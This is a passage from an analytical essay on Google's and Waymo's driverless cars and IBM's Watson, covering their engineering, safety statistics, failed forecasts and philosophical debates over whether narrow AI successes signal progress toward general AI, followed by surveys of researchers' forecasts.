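Google published little about its software, but Thrun and Urmson described the design in a 2011 talk, and Thrun's Stanford group published details of an improved Junior with a similar design. Gianchandani (2011), in *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works*, reports that Urmson called the spinning laser on the roof the heart of the system. The system built a three-dimensional picture from the reflections of the laser's 64 beams. Radars covered longer distances, and a camera detected traffic lights.

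Before the software could drive a route, people had to drive it one or more times with the sensors recording. Engineers turned the recordings into a map far more detailed than a road atlas. *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016), published by the project that became a separate company called Waymo, mentions the height of curbs, the width of intersections and the exact position of traffic lights and stop signs. People marked many of these features by hand.

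On the road, the car's software first had to find its position on the map. Satellite positioning could be wrong by several metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane. Levinson and Thrun, in *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*, solved this by matching laser readings to a map of the ground. The map divides the road into small squares and stores two numbers for each: the average brightness of the reflected laser light, *μ*, and how much the brightness varies, *σ*. The software considers many possible positions for the car. For each one, it works out which square every new reading *z* would have come from and checks whether the brightness fits. In simplified form,

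P(position | scan) ∝ P(position) × ∏ exp(−(*z* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²).

The first factor on the right is the probability of that position before the scan, given how the car has been moving. The product over all the squares is large when the readings agree with the map. A mismatch lowers it much more in a square that always looks the same, such as a stretch of painted lane line, than in one whose brightness often varies. With this method, Junior's typical sideways error was under 10 centimetres.

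Once the software knew the car's position, it could compare the new readings with the recorded ones and discount fixed objects. Something in both was probably a pole or a mailbox, while something only in the new readings might be a pedestrian. Junior also compared successive scans. If a patch of road was empty in one and occupied in the next, something had probably moved into it.

The software then grouped nearby readings into objects, tracked the position and speed of each, and used its shape and motion to class it as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Levinson and colleagues report about 98% accuracy when grouping and tracking worked. Grouping was the weak point. When a pedestrian pressed a crosswalk button, the software merged the person with the pole and did not recognise a pedestrian.

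From each object's position and speed, the software could estimate where it would be over the next moments, and it planned around that prediction. Junior's planner generated thousands of candidate paths a second, threw out those that needed too sharp a turn or too much acceleration, and gave the rest a cost. For sideways movement, such as a lane change, the cost was

*C* = *k*₁ ∫ (jerk)² d*t* + *k*₂*T* + *k*₃*d*².

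Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. *T* is the time the movement takes, and *d* is the car's distance from the centre of its intended path at the end. The constants *k* are weights, so a larger *k*₁ gives gentler lane changes and a larger *k*₂ gives quicker ones. A similar formula covered speed and the distance to the vehicle in front. The car followed the combination with the lowest score, and the software soon planned again with new readings.

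Engineers supplied the map, the kinds of object to recognise and the terms of the cost formula, and none of these would help the software with another task.

### When the road and the map disagreed

A car that relies on a map has trouble when the road changes. In *Hands-Off Training*, published in Scientific American in 2011, Urmson said that shifting a road's lanes half a lane to the left "would probably confuse the car today". Every test car carried two people to watch the system and take over, and Urmson conceded that Google had not yet really addressed how to handle the unexpected without them. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) likened the car to a train on invisible tracks.

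Brad Templeton, who worked with Google's team, points out in *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* that even with a wrong map, a driverless car's sensors still detect a traffic cone or a flagman, so the car will not simply drive into them. Deciding where to go instead is harder. Templeton suggests following the vehicle in front, if there is one, which is often a good solution.

John Leonard, whose team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came fourth in the 2007 contest, admired Google's results but doubted that they would scale. He recalled a 1995 cross-country trip in a Carnegie Mellon vehicle that steered itself for 98.2% of the distance while people worked the pedals. People had to take over the steering for the remaining 1.8%, about 50 miles. Leonard argued that no amount of mapping would cover such moments, because they call for common sense. He gave the example of a box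 falling off a vehicle ahead, when swerving might be worse than hitting it.

Urmson told a story in the cars' favor. A test car once stopped at a crosswalk for no reason he could see, and he had begun to blame a software fault when an elderly woman stepped out from behind a row of parked cars. Both men had a point. The sensors could sometimes detect what a human driver would miss, but safety depends on how rarely the whole system fails, which a few anecdotes cannot establish.

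### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked out how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are reliable. Their paper, *Driving to Safety*, starts from the US record for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

Let *F* be the chance of a death on any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than *F*, a tester must drive so far without a death that a car with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

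(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*.

With *F* = 1.09 / 100,000,000, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Google's 140,000 miles in 2010 were about one two-thousandth of that distance. At the average American death rate, drivers would have had a better than 99.8% chance of covering 140,000 miles without a death, so the lack of deaths was almost no evidence of the cars' safety. Crashes are far more common, at 190 reported per 100 million miles, but at that rate drivers would average only about 0.27 crashes over 140,000 miles and have a 77% chance of none. Google's cars also had safety drivers to prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

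The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million under the same method. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. By 2015 Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries.

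Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish by test driving how safe the cars were in terms of deaths before putting them on sale. Injuries are more frequent, so establishing safety on injuries takes a minimum of only 3.9 million miles. These figures are optimistic because they treat the rate for human drivers as fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, mostly because of better vehicles. It is also unclear after each major software change whether the earlier miles still count.

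### The forecasts for 2020

Forecasts were far more optimistic than such evidence justified. In the 2011 Scientific American article, Urmson called a decade "a safe estimate" for when the technology would reach consumers, but added that it was really hard to say. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was bolder in September 2012, when California's governor came to the company to sign a law on testing driverless cars. Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In August 2013, Nissan announced that it would have several commercially viable models ready by 2020. In a 2015 TED talk, Urmson said that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen.

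Carmakers and their rivals also made forecasts as investment grew. In August 2016, Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in use for ride-hailing by 2021. That October, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Everyone making these forecasts had products to sell, or investors and engineers to attract, so the forecasts are better evidence of what companies wanted the public to expect than of what engineers privately believed.

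Waymo came closest. In December 2018 it began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, mostly with safety drivers. In October 2020 it began offering the public there rides with nobody at the wheel. Urmson's prediction of a decade was therefore about right for part of the Phoenix area, and Brin's prediction was off by three years. Tesla had no robotaxis on the road in 2020. It started a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

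Several competitors gave up. Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2022, Ford stopped funding Argo AI, which was building its driverless system. General Motors closed the taxi business of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, a little over a year after a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

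In *Toward Robotic Cars*, published months before Google's announcement, Thrun wrote that the main elements of driverless cars were in place but that every component had to become "orders of magnitude more reliable". He also noted that none of the contests had tested how a car copes with moved lanes or construction zones. Anyone who read only of the 140,000 miles would have missed these problems, because a long drive with a safety driver shows that the main elements work but gives little evidence about the rare failures that determine whether a car can operate without one.

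### Driverless taxis and trucks in late 2026

Waymo's service has since grown quickly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo began opening the service to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing the total to 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo does not disclose the exact size of its fleets.

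Figures from California's regulator are more reliable because the state requires companies to file them. They show that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and the highest monthly total yet. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the same data that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive. That is hard to reconcile with the goal Google announced in 2010 of cutting emissions.

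The cars still depend on people, though nobody sits at the wheel. When the software cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote worker, for example about which lanes traffic cones have closed. The worker answers but does not steer. This dependence caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many first sent requests for confirmation. These created a backlog, cars stood still in intersections, and the company suspended the service.

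The best evidence on safety concerns injuries. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), examined 7.14 million miles that its cars had driven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023 with no human driver, in the car or at a distance. Their study, later published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against about 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes, compared with about 20 at the human rate. Three is a small number, but chance would very rarely produce so large a gap.

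Later data point the same way with many more crashes. Waymo compares its record with the number of crashes that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 262 | 10 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 102 | 57 |
| With pedestrians | 66 | 5 |
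| With cyclists | 46 | 7 |
| With motorcyclists | 31 | 6 |
| All types, including those not listed | 645 | 111 |

The overall reduction is about 83%. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, where the driver in front can often do little. The company collects and analyses these data itself, which calls for some caution, but it must report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, so outsiders can check the counts. The human figures need more adjustment because people do not report many minor injuries, and a benchmark that misses them makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the human average includes old cars and drunk drivers. The comparison shows that Waymo's service is safer than typical driving in the places where it runs, but not that the software would drive more safely than a sober, attentive person in a modern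 car, or do as well on roads Waymo has not mapped.

The record on deaths is harder to interpret. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, less than half of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, killing a person in another vehicle. The taxi could hardly have prevented this, but a simple count of deaths in crashes involving driverless cars includes it, just as the human figure includes drivers who were not at fault.

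Waymo has also had to issue several recalls, usually carried out as software updates. The first, in February 2024, came after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while it was being towed at an odd angle. The software had wrongly predicted the truck's movement. Later recalls followed a collision with a utility pole, collisions with gates and chains, and, in December 2025, cases of cars passing school buses that had stopped for children. Most drivers would recognise such situations at once. They are among the rare cases that Leonard had worried about, although the injury figures suggest that such failures have not outweighed the crashes the software avoids.

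Driverless trucks came later and in smaller numbers. Aurora, a company led by Urmson, began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said its system did not need one.

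## Does success at one task bring general AI closer? The arguments

The software in Waymo's taxis drives far better than Google's did in 2010, and driving is still all it can do. Watson never grew into a general system either. Yet many people took the two machines as signs that general AI was on its way, usually without spelling out why. Written in full, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People need general intelligence to do this task.
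2. A machine now does the task.
3. So machines are gaining general intelligence.

### What a task needs

"Need" is ambiguous here. It may mean only that people use their general abilities to do the task. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road, in case a child follows it, is using knowledge of children as well as traffic. But a machine may do the same task by another method, so the fact that people use general abilities doesn't show that a machine must.

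Or "need" may mean that nothing without general intelligence could do the task. The conclusion would then follow, because any machine that did the task would have general intelligence. But Watson won Jeopardy! without general intelligence, so the claim was false for that game.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made this stronger claim about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he guessed that any program able to beat every human player would be generally intelligent and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue showed he was wrong, and he came to think less of such feats. Durusau (2014), in *Hofstadter on Watson and Siri*, quotes an interview in which Hofstadter calls good chess and rough translation impressive only "if you don't look at the details". He denied that Watson was thinking.

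A more cautious version treats the machine's success as evidence rather than proof. Let *G* be the hypothesis that general AI is getting close, and *E* the machine's success. Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds of *G* after *E* = odds of *G* before *E* × P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | not *G*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a quiz win by 2011 had an 80% chance if general AI was close and a 60% chance if it wasn't. Someone who had put the probability that general AI was close at 10% should then raise it to about 13%. The shift is small because IBM picked one game and spent years building a machine for it, and a good team could succeed at that whether or not general AI was close. Success at a task the makers had not prepared for would be much stronger evidence, since narrow engineering would seldom produce it.

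### Whether the machines did the task

One can also question whether a machine really did the task. Watson played a version of Jeopardy! without pictures or sound. In the Life Stories interview *David Ferrucci, Computer Scientist* (2024), Ferrucci puts the chance that Watson would lose the televised match at 25 to 30%. He feared that people would then think his team had failed. A few unlucky clues would have led the public to the opposite conclusion about the same machine.

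Answering quiz clues also takes less understanding than people might suppose. Northwestern University's *View from the Intersection* (2012) says that deeper questions require a reader to build what it reads into a coherent model, as a student does with a textbook, and calls this an open problem. Someone following a political crisis has to keep such a model up to date for months and cope with sources that are wrong. Watson did neither, and its sources were mostly reliable ones such as encyclopedias. Boris Katz of MIT, whose research Watson drew on, called it "a great achievement" but "not yet the holy grail" in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011).

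Google's cars did not do the whole task of driving in 2010, because a safety driver sat ready to take over. Waymo's taxis come much closer, carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so they are a better test of whether success at driving leads toward general AI. Their software has gained no ability outside driving. So general intelligence is not necessary for most of what drivers do. It may be necessary for the remaining situations, where the software cannot tell how to proceed and Waymo turns to remote workers.

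That remainder fits the definition of intelligence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave at a 2021 workshop of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. He defined it as being able to "know what to do when you don't know what to do" (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*). He contrasted it with competence, which insect larvae have without comprehending what they do. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. On his view Watson could be intelligent, but calling it so would not make it any more general.

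### The first-step fallacy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four common fallacies about AI. The first is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. People who believe this see any impressive narrow system as progress toward general AI. Her examples include IBM's description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing".

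The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus described it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In 2012 Dreyfus added that calling something a first step assumes that a successful last step exists, when steady progress may never reach the goal.

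The reasoning is fallacious, but the conclusion may still be true. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, and it was a step towards crossing the Atlantic by air, because later builders kept and improved the brothers' method of controlling an aircraft. The useful question is how much of a success carries over to other tasks. IBM's engineers adapted Watson to another set of factual questions within weeks, but it carried over badly to cancer treatment. Google's detailed maps and path-planning rules were of no use outside driving.

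Mitchell suggests that language makes the mistake easier. She borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that those parts did what the names described. One of her modern examples is an IBM executive's boast that "Watson can read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". When MD Anderson tried to apply the technology to patients' records, getting it to read them usefully proved to be one of the hardest parts of the work.

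Ferrucci, Watson's chief designer, had been wary of such claims from the start. While his team was still building Watson, he told TechRadar that he did not want to repeat the time when AI "set all the wrong expectations". He was still optimistic, guessing that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation, within 10 to 50 years. But he thought this would take a general-purpose architecture that many researchers agreed on, not a better Watson. Looking back in the Life Stories interview, he calls Watson the most advanced system of its day for answering questions on any subject, and says that people hyped it as something more. He remained optimistic about general AI, but did not treat Watson's win as the evidence for it. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published by Packt, he says "we do know how to do it, we just need to prove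 that".

### Relevance, symbols and meaning

Dreyfus and Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, responded to Watson within weeks of the broadcast in *Watson Still Can't Think* (Kelly and Dreyfus 2011). They conceded that Dreyfus's old arguments against programs built from hand-written rules did not apply to a machine that learned from examples. Their new argument starts from Watson's answer of Toronto to a clue in the category U.S. Cities, a mistake it made partly because it treated category titles as only hints. A clue in that category might ask why Rochester, New York, grew, and the right answer would be the Erie Canal. A person sees at once that the mismatch with the category does not matter for the canal but rules out Toronto, whereas Watson could only give mismatches a low weight in general.

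Kelly and Dreyfus concluded that past frequency is no guide to relevance. They argued that people can tell what is relevant because things matter to them, whereas nothing matters to a computer. This difference is hard to see in a quiz or a chess game because only winning counts there.

Skeptics argue that a system trained on statistical patterns will keep making errors like Watson's answer of "Toronto" to a clue about U.S. cities, and that a machine doesn't care about anything. Only the first claim can be tested by building a better system.

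Searle's argument concerns only minds. He made it in a February 2011 Wall Street Journal article, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". Warthen's blog post *Just FYI* reprints the main passage, in which Searle applies his Chinese room argument to Watson. Like the man in the room, Watson has only symbols and rules for handling them. Because "symbols are not meanings," Searle concluded that Watson understood nothing.

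Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from Watson. In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, he argued that Watson chose answers by weighing many hypotheses statistically, and that the human brain understands language in much the same way. Critics who dismiss Watson's processing as mere statistics ought to dismiss the brain's too. People understand English even though no single neuron does.

Kurzweil had quarrelled with Searle for years. In an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued that computing power alone would not be enough and that engineers would learn to organise it by examining the brain in microscopic detail. Murphy (2015), a blogger on philosophy, admired *How to Create a Mind* but found its philosophical sections somewhat naive. The comparison with neurons is a reply to anyone who thinks that simple parts can never add up to understanding, but it doesn't show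 that Watson's parts did. Searle held that the brain's biology produces understanding and that running a program does not, and the statistical similarity between Watson and the brain doesn't settle whether he was right.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that general AI was near. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), they responded to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045, arguing that faster computers were not enough because somebody also had to write the software. Their objection did not depend on whether machines could understand or be conscious. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three routes to such software that they considered: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains in some way, or creating an equivalent from scratch.

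Allen and Greaves focused on the first route. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Progress therefore comes in irregular bursts and does not speed up steadily as computer chips had done. They held that nobody could create the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They did not see Watson as a shortcut. The science writer Matt Ridley reported in a 2012 column that Allen called its knowledge brittle and confined to its domain.

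Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Allen had said that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Kurzweil's main counter-argument, which Ridley found persuasive, is that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. The part of the genome that describes the brain, once compressed, comes to only about 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome has about one bit for every 500,000 of them. It must therefore describe patterns that repeat many times and leave learning to fill in the rest.

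That is a good reply to the idea that scientists would have to work out every circuit separately. It is a weaker argument that they will understand the brain soon, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. Both sides also focused mostly on studying the brain and said much less about building a working system that differs from it.

### The AI effect

Enthusiasts complained that people stop regarding a problem as a sign of intelligence once a machine has solved it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this an "odd paradox", and it is known as the AI effect. Kelly and Dreyfus, for example, write that most AI researchers see nothing intelligent, or even interesting, in the brute-force search that won at chess.

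The complaint about moving the goalposts is fair when a critic names a test, watches a machine pass it and only then decides that the test was worthless. But before 1997 it was reasonable to suspect that world-class chess required general intelligence, and once Deep Blue proved that it did not, critics were right to stop using chess as a test. Dreyfus did not move the goalposts on success in narrow domains, because he had been objecting to conclusions drawn from it for almost forty years before Watson played. He and Kelly did change their argument about how computers work, but they said so.

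However, if critics dismiss every task as soon as a machine can do it, no achievement could ever count as progress towards general AI. A test of breadth avoids this problem, because if a single system succeeds at many tasks its makers never prepared it for, its success cannot be explained by any one task being narrow.

### The 2014 article on "symptoms"

Four scientists drew a different inference from the two machines in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014). Hawking wrote the article with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a film about superintelligence, which they thought people might wrongly dismiss as fantasy.

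In the article, the four scientists called driverless cars, the Jeopardy! win and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana "merely symptoms" of an arms race in information technology, driven by unprecedented investment and a maturing theoretical foundation. They expected far greater achievements in the coming decades.

Hawking and his co-authors inferred that Watson and driverless cars had a common cause, money and better theory, and expected it to go on producing results. A doctor reasons the same way when a rash points to an illness that may have other effects later. They did not suggest that either machine would itself develop into general AI, so their argument does not commit the first-step fallacy, the mistake of placing such machines on a line that ends in general AI.

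The article's argument holds only if the common cause of these successes, investment and maturing theory, was real, would last, and would lead to more than further narrow systems. The article gives no investment figures and does not identify the theory that had matured. It argues that no physical law prevents particles from being organised to compute better than a human brain does. That establishes that such machines are possible, but not that investment would produce them within decades. In its best-known comparison, the article says that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on. The comparison assumes a known arrival date, which no one had for AI. The article's call for more research on the risks is easier to defend, because even a modest chance of so large a change would justify it.

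The authors sorted the risks by how soon they might arise. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that select and destroy targets by themselves, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty banning them. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and great economic dislocation, as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had argued. In the long term, machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had suggested in 1965. Such machines could outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The authors wrote that AI's impact would depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone could. The AAAI panel had played down this worry about loss of control five years earlier.

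This argument depends little on Watson and the cars. Any other recent successes would have served as symptoms, and the long-term case rests on physics and on Good's idea from 1965. For these four authors, at least, the two machines look more like familiar illustrations than the reason for their concern.

### What general-purpose systems did to the arguments

General-purpose systems arrived within about a decade of Watson's quiz match, but they did not develop from Watson or driverless cars. They are large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from enormous amounts of writing. Mitchell traces their background to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was a neglected field until about 2010, when huge collections of web data, fast parallel chips and better training methods let it solve problems that earlier programs could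 not. The transformer, the network design behind the language models, followed in 2017.

Engineers wrote DeepQA's many separate scoring programs, and machine learning set the weights between them. Ferrucci told Life Stories that Watson "wasn't an LLM per se" but was "the beginning of that", a way to get value out of ordinary text. The comparison holds for the purpose Watson shares with LLMs, but much less for the method.

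Watson and GPT-3 differ most in how they take on new tasks. IBM's engineers needed a few weeks to move Watson from one kind of factual question to another. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without retraining. Its successors write programs, translate, summarise legal documents and discuss medical cases. Nobody built these systems for each task separately, so their range is a kind of evidence that Watson could not provide.

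METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long those people take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though with a wide margin of error. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about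 tenfold a year.

In May 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, objected to an earlier version of METR's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that success half the time is a low bar and that all the tasks were in software development. The graph did not show, for instance, that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He also credited much of the recent progress to tools that engineers had built around the models, such as programs that run and check code.

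Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that work inside AI companies is messier than any benchmark. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours. That is far below 27 hours at 50% success, although it is up from 23% in March. These objections concern how reliable the models are and how long a job they can manage, but they don't show that the models are narrow AI.

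Allen and Greaves's argument has fared worst. They held that the software would have to wait for a deep understanding of cognition, but engineers without that understanding built systems with very broad abilities from scratch, and still can't fully explain how they work. Allen and Greaves's forecast that no singularity will arrive by 2045 remains open, but it has lost its main support. Kurzweil was right that a compact design could learn a great deal, but wrong to expect that engineers would get there by copying the brain.

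Kelly and Dreyfus were mistaken that statistical learning could not handle relevance. Today's models also learn from patterns in text, and they routinely distinguish a harmless mismatch, like the Erie Canal, from one that rules out an answer, like Toronto. Perhaps nothing matters to these models, as Kelly and Dreyfus would insist, but if so, the task did not require caring.

The warning against the first-step fallacy still holds as a rule of reasoning. Watson's win was poor evidence that general AI was close, and the later arrival of general systems through other methods does not make it better evidence. But Dreyfus's further suggestion, in 2012, that there was no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI has not held up. Mitchell was right to list Deep Blue and Watson as false first steps, but she also included an outside description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence",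 which has turned out to be accurate.

The inference in the 2014 article has held up best, since heavy investment later produced much more than quiz machines and cars. The claim about mature theory is more doubtful, because Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers still did not fully understand why deep networks failed when they did.

Better machine performance does not affect Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* contrasts his thought experiment with Alan Turing's proposal that a computer able to pass for a person in online chat should count as intelligent. Searle assumes from the start that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, so a better machine only comes closer to the case he imagined, and the objections to his argument are as strong or as weak as they were in 1980. His conclusion also gives people no reason to worry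 less about jobs or loss of control, since a machine that understands nothing could still do the work.

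## What AI researchers forecast, from 2006 to the present

Searle, Dreyfus, Allen and Kurzweil gave their own views, while other researchers surveyed larger numbers of specialists. These surveys run from 2006, four years before Google's announcement, to the autumn of 2026. Most of the questions concern high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that matches people across most work. Each team wrote its own definition, and the differences can move the answers by decades. The usual result is a 50% date, the year by which a respondent gives HLMI an even chance of existing.

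### Polls taken before the demonstrations

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who also ran their own survey, collected earlier results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The oldest survey is from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. The most common answer, at 25%, was that computers would take more than fifty years to show adult human intelligence. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, and most of the rest thought it was substantial, so specialists were aware of this concern nearly forty years before Watson played.

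In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the summer workshop there. The audience included every living participant of that workshop, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. They voted by wireless handset on several questions, including the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered that question, 50 (41%) said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said it would never happen. The remaining 19% expected it within fifty years.

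The phrase "every other aspect" sets a very demanding standard, since it arguably covers humour and emotion, which a machine would not need for most jobs. On the same day the organisers asked when scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. With this wording, about half of the 89 people who answered chose a date within fifty years or said scientists already knew enough, and the share saying "never" fell to 21%.

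In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed a more hopeful audience at the second conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-09). They collected 21 signed responses on paper, and the response rate is unknown. Respondents gave dates for three achievements instead of one definition of HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. People who attend a conference on general AI usually already believe it is possible, so the gap between their answers and Dartmouth's is weak evidence of any change between 2006 and 2009.

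### The Oxford poll of January 2011

On 16 January 2011, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, polled the participants of a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system able to take a person's place in almost any mental work, even work that depends on original science, everyday good sense or dealing with other people. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. The middle half of the dates given for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought HLMI impossible.

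The last question asked how likely Watson was to win at Jeopardy!. The form dated the match 14–16 February, when it would be televised. The match had finished two days before the conference, and Watson had won, but the result was not yet public. One respondent wrote that Watson had already won. Sandberg and Bostrom attributed this to confusion with a practice match, and they were probably right.

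The median estimate of Watson's chances was 64.5%, and answers ranged from 30% to 90%. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), called this "a fairly mild confidence in Watson". The median was slightly below the odds that Ferrucci, Watson's chief designer, later gave. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%, but the differences between fields could have been due to chance.

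These answers limit how far the win should have changed a respondent's forecast. If *G* now stands for HLMI by some date and *E* for a Watson win, Bayes' rule gives

P(*G* | *E*) = P(*E* | *G*) × P(*G*) / P(*E*) ≤ P(*G*) / P(*E*),

because P(*E* | *G*) cannot exceed 1. If P(*E*) was 0.645, the win could multiply the probability of *G* by at most 1 / 0.645, or about 1.55. Take someone who held both median views, a 64.5% chance for Watson and a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028. After the broadcast this person could consistently raise the second figure to 15.5% at most, and only on the assumption that HLMI by 2028 was impossible unless Watson won in 2011. A looser link between the two would justify a smaller rise. People who had expected Watson to lose had more reason to revise their views, but nobody in this poll put its chances below 30%.

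Respondents could also name any milestone that would make them expect HLMI within five years. Nine of the 24 answers involved copying or matching the brain of an animal, from a mouse to an ape. Other milestones were winning an Oxford Union debate, matching the intelligence of a toddler or a seven-year-old, and doing AI research as well as a person. Nobody named a quiz win or a driverless car, although Google had announced its cars three months earlier and the questionnaire mentioned Watson. Some respondents may still have seen the two machines as smaller signs of progress, since the question asked only about milestones that would put HLMI within five years.

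Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the survey's results "with a large grain of salt" because the group was small and self-selected. Even so, the survey is the best surviving record of what people interested in general AI thought just before Watson appeared on television.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13

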